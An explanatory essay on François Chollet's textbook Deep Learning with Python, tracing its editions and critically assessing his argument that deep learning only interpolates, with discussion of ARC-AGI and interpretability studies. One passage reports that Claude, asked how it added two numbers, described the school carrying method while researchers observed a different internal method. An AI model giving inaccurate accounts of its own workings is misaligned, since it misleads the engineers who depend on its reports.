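# François Chollet's Deep Learning with Python and its account of deep learning's limits

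## The book, its readers and its three editions

*Deep Learning with Python* is a programming textbook by François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, an open-source library for building deep learning models. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Manning Publications published the first edition in 2017, the second in 2021 and the third in 2025. Chollet wrote the third with Matthew Watson, a Google engineer who helps maintain Keras. Most of the book teaches readers to build and train working models, but in the closing chapters Chollet argues that deep learning has built-in limits. He reasons that because it fits smooth curves to data, it handles only situations close to its training examples, and that general intelligence will need something more.

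### Readers and method

In the introduction to *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), Chollet and Watson say readers need reasonable fluency in Python and high-school mathematics, but no previous experience with machine learning. Their intended readers also include data scientists, graduate students and researchers who want a crash course in Keras. The requirements have hardly changed since the 2017 edition, which Manning advertised to people with intermediate Python skills.

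To suit their readers, Chollet and Watson use no mathematical notation. Where another textbook would print an equation, they print a few lines of code and explain the principle beside it. From chapter 2 onwards, each chapter is also a notebook, a document that mixes text with executable code, which readers can open in a browser, edit and rerun. Chollet and Watson strongly suggest doing this because they want readers to build their intuitions by seeing how models behave.

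### How a deep learning model learns

In ordinary programming, a person writes rules and the computer applies them to data. In machine learning, the programmer supplies data with the right answers, and the computer searches for the rules. Chapter 1 of *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. A programmer could write rules for telling a 6 from an 8, such as counting closed loops, but every odd bit of handwriting would break a rule and require another, which would interact with all the earlier ones. A learning system instead searches for the rules using many labelled digits.

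The search produces a model, a function that turns inputs into outputs. In deep learning, the function consists of layers, each of which applies a simple transformation to the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. What a layer does depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A network may have many millions of weights, and training means finding good values for them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. A loss function measures how far each output is from the right answer, and a procedure called gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

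For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w*, multiplies its input by *w*, and is trained on one example with input 2 and right answer 10. If *w* starts at 3, the output is 6 and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so the loss falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the slope from the weight. With a fraction of 0.1, *w* becomes 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, the output becomes 9.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. One more step takes *w* to 4.92 and the loss below 0.03. A real network adjusts all its weights at once in this way, using an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate the slopes. The method works only if the slopes exist, so the function the model computes has to change smoothly as the weights change. Chollet bases much of his later argument on that requirement.

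A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough weights can simply memorise them, including their quirks. Practitioners call this overfitting and guard against it by holding data back. In the workflow that Chollet and Watson summarise in the final chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, engineers use a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to compare versions of the model, and a test set to judge the chosen version. The test set has to be separate because repeatedly picking the version that scores best on the validation data fits the model to those data too. When the data are ordered in time, the held-back data should also come from a later period than the training data.

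A good test score shows that the model can handle new examples from the same source as its training data, but not how well it would do on examples from other sources. The closing chapters are largely about that second case.

Developers use the same procedure to make large language models (LLMs). These are deep learning models trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers, so developers could use far more data than before. Chollet and Watson say that some of these models have hundreds of billions of weights, used more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data, and cost tens of millions of dollars. A "base" LLM has had no further training for reasoning, a qualification that is important to how Chollet words his claims in 2025.

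### Why a manual ends with limits

At the start of *The Future of AI*, chapter 19 of the third edition, Chollet explains that he covers deep learning's limits because people who want to use a tool properly have to know what it cannot do. The same sentence appears in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of Manning's adaptation of the second edition for the programming language R.

This is practical advice for a working engineer, because someone has to decide before any modelling starts whether deep learning suits the problem at all. Chollet and Watson tell readers to check that their first model beats a trivial common-sense guess, and warn that it may not. The first edition was blunter about financial markets. A passage that one reader copied into a review on the Goodreads page for *Deep Learning with Python* (2017) cautions that machine learning suits data in which the past is a good guide to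 the future, and that past performance is a poor predictor of future returns in those markets. An early review, MLconf's *Deep Learning with Python by François Chollet*, summarised the advice on algorithmic trading as "don't". The closing chapters extend that caution to deep learning as a whole.

Chollet's second audience is readers who might go into fundamental research, and he offers them his thoughts on what the field is missing.

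The book's opening chapter prepares both groups. In the 2017 edition, it has a section headed "Don't believe the short-term hype", followed by "The promise of AI". The 2025 edition changed the first heading to "Beware of the short-term hype" but kept the pairing. Chollet argues for distrust mostly from history. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. When no such machine appeared, funders turned to other fields and the first "AI winter" began. The second followed in the early 1990s, after companies had spent over a billion dollars a year on expert systems. These programs were built from hand-written rules and proved expensive to maintain. Among more recent examples, Chollet says that OpenAI was telling recruits in 2016 that it would reach human-level general intelligence by 2020,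 and that pundits in early 2023 were forecasting mass unemployment within a year.

Chollet expects another correction, though a mild one, citing AI investment of more than $100 billion a year and revenue closer to $10 billion. Earlier in the same chapter, he puts generative AI's revenue at tens of billions, which would make the gap smaller. Manning began selling draft chapters in September 2024, according to its page for *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition*, so the lower figure may be the older one.

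The other half of the advice is to believe in the long-term vision. Chollet reprints a 2017 passage telling readers that AI would become their assistant and even their friend, help educate their children, watch over their health, deliver their groceries and drive them around. In 2025 he judges most of this true or nearly so, citing tens of millions of daily chatbot users and driverless cars in four American cities. He doesn't assess the predictions about health and groceries, but the passage has held up well. However, eight years may not count as the long term, and because Chollet put no dates on either half of the advice, a reader in 2017 could not have used it to tell the sound promises from the hype.

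Chollet calls current AI "cognitive automation", the encoding of human skills and knowledge, and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to face something unknown and adapt. This distinction gives readers a criterion for judging promises about AI: a promise is credible if it requires only automation, but suspect if it requires adaptation. He applies the same test when he tells readers, in passing, not to worry about AI taking over.

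### What changed between editions

The argument about limits has grown with each edition. It took up part of a chapter in the first, and by the third it had a long chapter of its own and a summary in the next chapter.

| Edition | Length | Closing chapters | Main content on limits and the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 384 pages | 9, "Conclusions" | Local and extreme generalization; the risk of anthropomorphizing models; models that resemble programs |
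| October 2021 | 504 pages | 14, "Conclusions" | Adds the purpose of intelligence, the shortcut rule and two kinds of abstraction |
| September 2025 | 648 pages | 19, "The future of AI", and 20, "Conclusions" | Adds the failures of LLMs, "Scale isn't all you need", ARC-AGI and test-time adaptation |

Before the 2017 edition was in print, Chollet adapted two of its sections into posts on the Keras blog. The section on limits became *The limitations of deep learning*, and the section after it became *The future of deep learning*. He signed both posts "May 2017", but they are dated 17 and 18 July on his website. The first opens with a note that it assumes significant experience of deep learning, such as a reader would have after chapters 1 to 8 of the book.

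For *Deep Learning with Python, Second Edition* (2021), Chollet rebuilt the chapter around the question of what intelligence is. One section title in his companion notebook to *Conclusions* is "The purpose of intelligence", where he asks why evolution produced brains that can adapt at all. Another names the shortcut rule, his term for how engineers who optimise a single measure of success reach it at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. He also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by overall similarity, as in recognising a beetle, and the other matches their exact structure, as in noticing that two pieces of code do the same job. Automated model tuning and alternatives to backpropagation, which each had a section in 2017, no longer have headings in the chapter.

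LLMs were still marginal when the second edition came out, about a year before ChatGPT. One Goodreads reader, who finished the book in 2025, noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 appear in it only as interesting examples of an architecture.

*Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition* (2025) therefore had a lot to update. Chollet now explains the limits mostly through LLMs, which he says struggle with unfamiliar problems, react to trivial changes of wording and learn procedures such as addition unreliably. In "Scale isn't all you need", he argues that bigger models and more data won't fix this. New sections cover ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests he began in 2019, and test-time adaptation, in which systems search, reason or retrain while they work on a problem. Watson is also named on the cover, but the "I" used throughout chapter 19 is Chollet, who refers to ARC-AGI as his own creation.

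Much of the 2017 text survives word for word or nearly so, including the examples of a network learning to land a rocket on the moon and a smiley face on a rock, but a passage about programming is absent from both closing chapters of the 2025 edition. In it, Chollet asked readers to imagine millions of descriptions of software features, each paired with the code that engineers had written for it. Even with all that data, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the codebase. More generally, he put programming, the scientific method and long-term planning beyond deep learning's reach, whatever the amount of data. Chapter 1 of the 2025 edition lists programming assistants among deep learning's breakthroughs. Chollet treats the persistence of his complaints since 2017 as evidence for them, but the missing example suggests that he set deep learning's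 limits too narrowly in at least one case.

### Reception as a textbook

Manning claims to have sold more than 100,000 copies of the book, and Chollet's website lists twelve translations of the first edition. About 93 percent of the roughly 1,400 readers who had rated it on Goodreads gave it four or five stars. There is less evidence of classroom use. One of those readers reported in 2021 having seen it as a required text in graduate syllabuses, alongside the more mathematical textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues.

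The book also has a parallel series for R, a language popular with statisticians. Chollet and J. J. Allaire published *Deep Learning with R* (2018) within months of the original, and Kim (2020) reviewed it for the journal *Biometrics*. A second edition followed, and then *Deep Learning with R, Third Edition* (2026), by Chollet and Tomasz Kalinowski. The R versions keep the closing chapters. Since its third edition, the Python book has been free to read on the *Deep Learning with Python* website.

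Reviewers mostly praise the book's clear explanations and working code. The sharpest complaint on Goodreads came in 2018 from a reader who said the book explains almost nothing about how deep learning works and called it "more like a user manual for Keras". Another thought the lack of notation sometimes made ideas harder to follow, because the reader has to decode them from snippets of Python. Part of this criticism is about theory that Chollet never promised to cover. But the lack of theory matters at the end of the book, where Chollet claims that most programs have no practical equivalent as a smooth function of the kind gradient descent can learn. A reader who has learned only by running examples has few means of checking that claim.

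Hardly any reviewer tries to dispute the book's claims about the limits of deep learning. The MLconf review describes the contents topic by topic but stops at generative models, just before the last chapter. On Goodreads, a few readers welcome the candour about limits, and one contrasts it with the exaggeration in most other resources. Another quotes the conclusions and seems to approve of them. None of the most prominent reviews there disputes the claims themselves.

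The blog posts and Chollet's public remarks drew more of a response. On the day the first post went up, a participant in the forum of fast.ai, an online deep learning course, started the thread *The limitations (and the future) of deep learning* (2017) and called the contrast between local and extreme generalization inspiring. At the end of that year, the psychologist Gary Marcus used a remark of Chollet's as an epigraph to *Deep Learning*, a critique arguing that deep learning must be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. Chollet had said that returns were already diminishing in vision and speech, where deep learning had transformed the state of the art. Marcus also thanked Chollet for comments on the draft.

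## The argument that deep learning only interpolates

Chollet's argument begins with the shape of natural data and ends with what deep learning cannot do at any scale. The first half is in chapter 5 of the 2025 edition and the second half in chapter 19, though much of it dates from 2017. It has six steps:

1. Natural data, such as images of digits, lies on manifolds. These are smooth surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them.
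2. A deep learning model is a smooth curve with many adjustable weights, and gradient descent bends the curve until it roughly follows the manifold.
3. The model therefore handles new inputs by interpolation, placing them between known examples on the manifold. This works only with dense sampling, meaning training examples that cover the whole manifold closely.
4. Most programs are not smooth mappings, or have no smooth equivalent that a network of practical size could learn.
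5. Reasoning and planning depend on such programs, so they stay out of reach.
6. More data and bigger models don't help, because the result is still a curve.

Someone could accept the first three steps, which explain why deep learning works, and still reject the last three.

### The paper ball and the shuffled labels

MNIST, a standard data set for beginners, consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel takes one of 256 values, so the number of possible images is nearly 1,900 digits long. Almost none of these images look like handwriting. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet and Watson explain that those that do are connected, meaning that a series of tiny changes can turn any digit into any other, and nearly every image along the way still looks like a digit. They extend this "manifold hypothesis" to all natural data, including faces, voices and language.

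The hypothesis is easy to accept for images but harder for text, since nothing lies halfway between "guilty" and "not guilty". Models address this by turning words into lists of numbers. Whether the resulting points form a smooth surface is an empirical question, and Chollet and Watson say only that the hypothesis is accurate as far as anyone knows.

Chollet compares a manifold to a crumpled ball of paper to explain what a network does with it. The sheet is two-dimensional, but crumpling it into three dimensions brings distant parts together. If one half of the sheet were covered in 3s and the other in 8s, no straight cut through the ball would separate them. Each layer makes one simple movement, and together the movements flatten the sheet until the two halves are easy to tell apart. Because gradient descent requires every movement to be smooth, the network can bend and stretch the paper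 but not tear it. Chollet called this "a significant constraint" in his 2017 post on the Keras blog, and the phrase is still in the final chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*.

The network alone cannot explain why deep learning generalizes, because the same network can also learn random labels. Chollet and Watson show this by shuffling the MNIST labels, so that a picture of a 7 may be labeled 2, and training a small network on the result for 100 passes. The training loss falls as usual, but the validation loss never improves. The network has memorized the training images. A network of the same design generalizes well when trained on the true labels, so Chollet and Watson conclude that generalization comes mostly from structure in the data. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that networks generalize by interpolating.

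### Marcus and the even numbers

Marcus had found better evidence in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy numbers. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and he used only even numbers for training. The networks then copied some even numbers that weren't in the training set, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), for instance, a network would answer 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training had never included a 1 in the last place, and the networks kept producing a 0 there. Adding units or layers didn't help.

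Marcus called the region around the training examples the "training space" and concluded that the networks could interpolate within it but not extrapolate beyond it. In his 2018 critique of deep learning, he remarked that Chollet makes "quite similar points" in the closing chapters of *Deep Learning with Python*, and counted him among a growing number of researchers emphasising such limits.

However, "copy the number" and "copy the number but always end in 0" fit the even numbers equally well. People choose the first rule because of assumptions they already hold. The network's failure could therefore be remedied either by training data that vary in every relevant way or by building better assumptions into the network. Marcus acknowledges that built-in assumptions can work. Convolution, a common design for image networks, assumes that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.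 He adds that this solves only one class of problem.

Marcus grants that, with infinite data, deep learning could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, but says problems arise because data are always finite. Chollet makes a stronger claim, since he also thinks most programs have no practical equivalent as a neural network.

Other early readers found the geometric picture persuasive. The blog post *Link* (2017) said that the picture exposed probable mistakes in speculations its writer had published the day before.

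### Interpolation or extrapolation?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun denied that networks interpolate. By their definition, a network interpolates at a new point only if the point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. For dots on a page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

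In high dimensions, new points almost never land inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a *d*-dimensional ball. For large *d*, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points. With 100 dimensions that is roughly 11 trillion points, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions. Yet networks classify new images very well, so by this definition they routinely extrapolate successfully.

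Chollet means something different by interpolation. He and Watson point out that averaging the pixels of two digits usually doesn't produce a valid digit, whereas moving along the manifold from one to the other does. Suppose the training points are the twelve hour marks on a clock face. A new point on the rim halfway between 2 and 3 lies between two training points along the rim, but outside the twelve-sided figure that joins the marks. Chollet would call this interpolation and Balestriero and colleagues would call it extrapolation, so part of the dispute is about how to define interpolation.

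But Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated the reply that interpolation happens in a better space than raw pixels. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and looked at the 512 numbers it computes for each image. When they kept 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26 percent did, and with 30, only 1 percent did.

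Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answered that even the space of those numbers is not the right one, because the data may lie on a much simpler surface within it. The study used small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer and then restore them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

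Compression can mislead, though. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that when standard methods reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions, some corners appear to lie among the others, although none is inside the hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check is a reasonable safeguard, but it doesn't prove that the original network relies on the compressed coordinates.

Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that closeness to the training examples predicted a correct answer better than being inside the hull did is more useful to Chollet. This pattern was stronger in better models. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance. So the evidence favours Chollet's third step, at least for small image classifiers, but it is much less informative about LLMs.

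### Adding two numbers

Addition is Chollet's main example of a program that networks learn badly. In chapter 19 of *Deep Learning with Python*, he asks readers to imagine training a Transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936, written as strings of digits. He says it would become very accurate but keep making mistakes, because it would guess answers by interpolating between sums it has seen.

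The 9,000 four-digit numbers form 81 million ordered pairs. Even 300,000 training examples would cover less than 0.4 percent of them. The school method works for every pair. In 4357 + 8936, the units make 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens make 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, the hundreds make 12, and the thousands make 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, which gives 13293.

Interpolation is poorly suited to this problem because similar questions can have very different answers. For example, 1999 + 8000 = 9999, but 1999 + 8001 = 10000, which has no digits in common with 9999.

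However, whether 300,000 examples are sparse depends on how the network represents the problem. If it treats each whole sum as a point, the examples cover almost none of the space. But a network that works column by column has only 200 cases to learn, since there are 100 possible pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. The training examples contain 1.2 million columns, so each case appears about 6,000 times on average. Whether the sampling is dense therefore depends on the network as well as the data, which makes Chollet's third step harder to apply than it looks.

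Nor does a network have to be discontinuous to add exactly. Let *s* be the sum of two digits and any incoming carry, so that *s* is a whole number from 0 to 19. The outgoing carry is

*c* = max(0, *s* − 9) − max(0, *s* − 10)

and the digit to write down is *s* − 10*c*. If *s* is 9 or less, both terms are 0 and there is no carry. If *s* is 10 or more, the terms differ by exactly 1. The function max(0, *x*) is one of the most common building blocks in deep learning, and the book's own MNIST networks use it. Joining four copies of this small circuit gives a network that adds any two four-digit numbers without error.

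Chollet partly concedes the point. He says that a continuous manifold can contain discrete programs to an extent, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. The comparison is too pessimistic for the adding circuit, which needs no extra weights to cover more sums of the same length. Longer sums do need another copy of the circuit for each extra column, unless something runs the same copy in a loop.

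The harder question is whether gradient descent would find such a solution. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a small Transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, showing it 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. Much later in training, it got nearly all the others right. Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network and found that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added them by rotation. This is a smooth geometric transformation, as Chollet says it must be, but it is also a general method for the whole problem rather than a guess based on nearby sums. The problem was tiny, though, and 30 percent is far denser coverage than 0.4 percent.

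LLMs seem to use a mix of methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the answer, and another finds the last digit exactly from a memorised table of digit pairs. The estimate resembles the interpolation Chollet describes. The table is closer to what children learn, although the model has no step for carrying.

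Chollet also claims that LLMs are only about 70 percent accurate at addition when they don't use a programming language to do the sum. He doesn't give a source, the model or the length of the numbers, and accuracy can depend heavily on length. If a model got each digit of an answer right independently 93 percent of the time, it would get about 80 percent of three-digit answers right, 70 percent of five-digit answers and only 22 percent of 21-digit answers. The leading models of 2026 do far better than 70 percent on sums like the one in his example. They can write out the columns one at a time, and they make mistakes mainly when the numbers are very long or they have to answer immediately.

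### Wording and understanding

Chollet also cites how LLMs respond to small changes in a question. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the trick question with one kilo of each was so common in its training data. In another riddle, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, since Alice is also his sister. According to Chollet, LLMs usually get this right with the numbers common on the internet but soon go wrong with others.

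Chollet explains this by likening a prompt to an address in a database of memorised facts and small programs. A slightly different prompt leads to a slightly different location, which may hold a worse program. Developers have since fixed the best-known failures, but Chollet says they did so case by case, with more than 25,000 people employed full time to review errors and supply better answers. He adds, without giving an example, that even the repaired prompts fail when changed slightly.

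One part of this argument is weak. Chollet says that if LLMs really understood a request, adding "think step by step" would make no difference, because the phrase tells them nothing new about the task. But the phrase changes how much calculation they do. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use each one as input for the next, so it may solve a problem that it couldn't solve in a single pass, just as a person does better at long division with scrap paper.

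Chollet uses these failures to warn against anthropomorphism. People readily attribute beliefs and intentions to objects, so when a model answers fluently, they assume it understands the answer as they do. He says it doesn't, because it was trained only on the much narrower task of matching inputs to targets. That doesn't follow, because the training task doesn't determine what a model learns in order to do it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was also trained only to match inputs to targets, and it learned a general method of addition.

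The warning is sound as practical advice, though. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying, but they had observed a different method inside the model. An engineer who trusted the explanation would have been wrong about how the model worked.

### From a product description to a codebase

In 2017, Chollet argued that no amount of data would enable a deep learning model to turn a product description into a codebase. This was his leading example of a task beyond deep learning's reach. By late 2026, coding agents were doing this routinely and often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

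Chollet could reply that these systems are more than deep learning models. A coding agent is an LLM working in a loop, where it writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Its developers first train the LLM on text, as usual, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may also write pages of reasoning before it answers.

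Chollet's claim covers these systems even if they use reinforcement learning. In the second Keras post, he wrote that his points applied to any form of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, because where the labels come from makes no fundamental difference.

Tools are a better defence, and the 2025 edition makes an exception for models that use Python to add. But a Python interpreter only runs code. The LLM still has to work out what code to write, which Chollet had called impossible.

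The strongest defence is the model's long written reasoning. Everything the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the system can repeat the network's calculation as often as a problem requires, like an adding circuit moving from column to column. In 2017, Chollet thought that recurrent networks, which apply the same transformation in a loop, were slightly less limited than other networks. He still considered them extremely limited, because each step was smooth and their memory consisted of points in a continuous space. An LLM's written reasoning is a memory made of discrete symbols, so his objection about memory doesn't apply to it.

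If Chollet means only that one pass through a fixed network cannot carry out a procedure of unlimited length, he is right, but this claim is much narrower than the one he made in 2017. It also doesn't fully justify his software example. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, could turn a written comment into a short working function just by predicting the next piece of text.

I think the underlying mistake is to treat writing a program as if it were the same as running one.

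A network may be a poor tool for sorting a list of ten numbers, as Chollet says, and still write a correct sorting function, because the function is a piece of text that resembles many others. Chollet comes close to saying this in the 2025 chapter, where he suggests that useful programs, taken together, may form something close to a smooth manifold. He gives this as a reason to let deep learning guide the search for programs. But if he is right, a model that only interpolates could write a great deal of new software, and the fact that most programs are not smooth would not put programming out of reach.

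His claim about scale has held up somewhat better. In 2025 he wrote that models had grown by four or five orders of magnitude since 2017 without any progress on the problems he had identified, and that the benchmarks that seemed to show progress mostly rewarded memorisation. The claim that there was no progress is hard to reconcile with Copilot, which owed much to scale. But base LLMs barely improved on ARC-AGI as they grew, and the largest gains in reasoning came after developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning to scale.

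The new mathematical proofs are harder for him to explain, because they cannot have been in the training data. He could still describe them as interpolations between known proofs at some high level of abstraction. But any success could be described that way, unless someone can say how far a problem lies from the training data before a model tries to solve it.

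## Local and extreme generalization, and a test to tell them apart

To know whether a system reasons or only interpolates, one has to judge how unfamiliar its problems are. Chollet has worked on this since 2017. He began by naming degrees of generalization, used them to define intelligence in 2019, and built a test, ARC-AGI, around that definition.

### Pets, cars and rockets

In the first Keras post, Chollet contrasted local generalization, the ability to handle new inputs that stay close to the training data, with extreme generalization, the ability to adapt to situations never met before using very little or no new data. He later placed broad generalization between the two, and in *Deep Learning with Python* he defines it as dealing with "unknown unknowns" within a single broad domain.

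The book's classifier for cats and dogs generalizes locally. It recognizes pets it has never seen, in new light or from a new angle, because its developers expected those variations and the training pictures include many of them. Chollet contrasts this with a model trained on ImageNet that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. He says the training data had no sofas, but ImageNet's standard categories include "studio couch", so the model may instead have relied too much on spots.

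A self-driving car needs broad generalization to handle any situation on the road, including those its engineers never imagined. So does a robot that must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. In 2025, Chollet thought engineers were getting closer to such machines by combining deep learning with handcrafted models of the world.

Chollet uses people as his example of extreme generalization. He says a deep learning model would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. People also learn to walk through a city without dying, while a network would have to die thousands of times before it avoided cars, and would have to relearn most of what it knew in the next city.

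These terms are easier to apply to imagined cases than to real systems. Driving is plainly one domain, but it is unclear whether "anything one can do with text" is one domain or thousands. Whether a success counts as broad also depends on what the developers anticipated, which outsiders may not know.

Chollet similarly distinguishes automatons, which carry out fixed programs, from intelligent agents, which adapt as they go. He counts thermostats, trained networks and insects as automatons. He suggests that brains became intelligent when animals' lives grew too unpredictable for evolution to hardcode the right behaviour. The distinction is less sharp than he makes it, since honeybees learn which colours of flower hold nectar.

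### Is the comparison with people fair?

Engineers who aimed rockets at the moon started with Newton's laws, centuries of astronomical observations and many years of schooling. They also needed more than a few attempts. The Soviet Union made its first soft landing, with Luna 9 in 1966, after about a dozen tries. A dozen is still far fewer than a million, so a weaker version of Chollet's example holds.

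The pedestrian is a worse example. Children learn about traffic from adults who hold their hands and warn them, and the adults know the danger partly because cars have killed other people. A network could also train in a simulator, where dying does no harm.

Evolution also gives people a head start, and its size depends on what is counted. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. A petabyte of training text is more than a million times as much, so by this measure people learn from remarkably little. But the genome is the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, in which countless organisms died. If we count only the genome and not the search that produced it, a developer could likewise count a trained LLM's weights as innate knowledge and leave out the training that produced them.

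The fairest way to compare a person and a machine is to test what each can do with a new problem today, regardless of what it took to prepare them, and ARC-AGI does roughly this.

### From skill to efficiency

Chollet thinks AI researchers spent decades measuring the wrong thing. He blames the shortcut rule, by which engineers who optimise one measure sacrifice whatever it leaves out. For example, in 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted how customers would rate films, but never used the winning system because it was too complicated and expensive to run.

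Chess is his larger example. Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, hoped that a chess-playing machine would need perception, reasoning, memory and study. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through an enormous number of positions. (Chollet calls its algorithm A-star, but it was alpha-beta search.) Researchers learned little about human thought from its victory. Chollet concludes that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because engineers can achieve it with more data or handwritten rules.

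In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula in that paper gives a system credit on each task of

difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages the result over many tasks. The difficulty is higher when the training reveals less of the solution. For example, suppose two students with 10 units of prior knowledge pass the same exam, whose difficulty is 1. If one needed 10 units of study, the ratio is 1/20. If the other needed 100, it is 1/110, so the first student counts as more than five times as intelligent.

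In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says that such a ratio can quantify intelligence precisely. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because the 2019 paper measures these quantities by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method can find that length. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. It tries to give everyone the same starting knowledge and sets tasks that neither the test taker nor its developer has seen.

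### How an ARC-AGI task works

Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and then apply it to a new input. The tasks assume only "Core Knowledge", the basic understanding of things like objects and numbers that people are thought to be born with, and they never involve language. Here is a small invented task in the same format, with digits for colours and dots for empty squares:

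```
         Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Input    3 . .        . . .        . 6 .        7 . 2
         . . .        . 4 .        . . .        . . .
         . . .        . . .        . 5 .        8 . .

Output   . . .        . . .        . . .
         . . .        . . .        . 6 .          ?
         3 . .        . 4 .        . 5 .
```

In example 1, the 3 moves from the top to the bottom. Perhaps squares move down two places, the grid turns upside down, or squares fall to the floor. Only the last idea fits example 2, because the 4 moves down one place, and turning the grid over would have left it in the middle. In example 3, the 6 stops on top of the 5, so squares fall until something blocks them. In the test grid, the 8 therefore stays put, the 7 lands on top of it, and the 2 falls to the floor.

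Every square has to be right. Nine squares in ten possible colours allow a billion different answers, so guessing is unlikely to work even with the three tries Chollet describes.

Schooling and culture probably help people solve ARC-AGI tasks. Chollet says ARC-AGI looks much like Raven's matrices, a standard IQ test. Average scores on Raven's rose too fast during the twentieth century for genetic change to explain.

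The evidence on human scores is also weaker than it seems. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run a yearly contest on the test. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), reports that only two people tried the private tasks of the first version, and they scored 97 and 98 percent. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some people can solve each task, but a typical person may not solve them all.

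### Fifty thousand times larger

Chollet's main evidence for "Scale isn't all you need" comes from ARC-AGI. He writes that base LLMs grew by a factor of roughly 50,000 between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, while their scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, rose only from 0 to around 10 percent. That is about two percentage points for every tenfold increase in scale.

The scoring hides some progress because a nearly correct grid earns nothing. A model that gets each square right independently 95 percent of the time will complete a 10-by-10 grid less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per square, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. Slow improvement could look like none for years and then like a sudden leap. Still, models improved very quickly on most other tests over the same period. Chollet's explanation is that memory is enough for those tests.

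Scores rose sharply once developers turned to test-time adaptation. In test-time training, the model adjusts some of its weights using the few examples in the task. In test-time search, it tries many lines of reasoning or many small programs and keeps the best. Every top entry in the 2024 contest used one or the other. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Chollet reports that o3 scored 76 percent at about $200 a task and 88 percent at over $20,000 a task.

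Chollet's announcement at the time, reproduced in Willison (2024), gives the same scores of 75.7 percent and, with 172 times as much computing, 87.5 percent. The costs are harder to reconcile. According to the announcement, the cheaper run stayed within a $10,000 limit, which would cover only 50 of the set's 100 tasks at the book's figure of $200 a task. The book's figure presumably comes from a later, higher estimate. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, which exist for that purpose, but GPT-2 had no such training.

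Chollet says that a score of 88 percent beat the "nominal human baseline", although earlier in the chapter he tells readers that they would easily score above 95 percent. He then discounts the result because of its cost, comparing it to cracking a code with a supercomputer. It is reasonable to care about cost, but his definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, not computing power.

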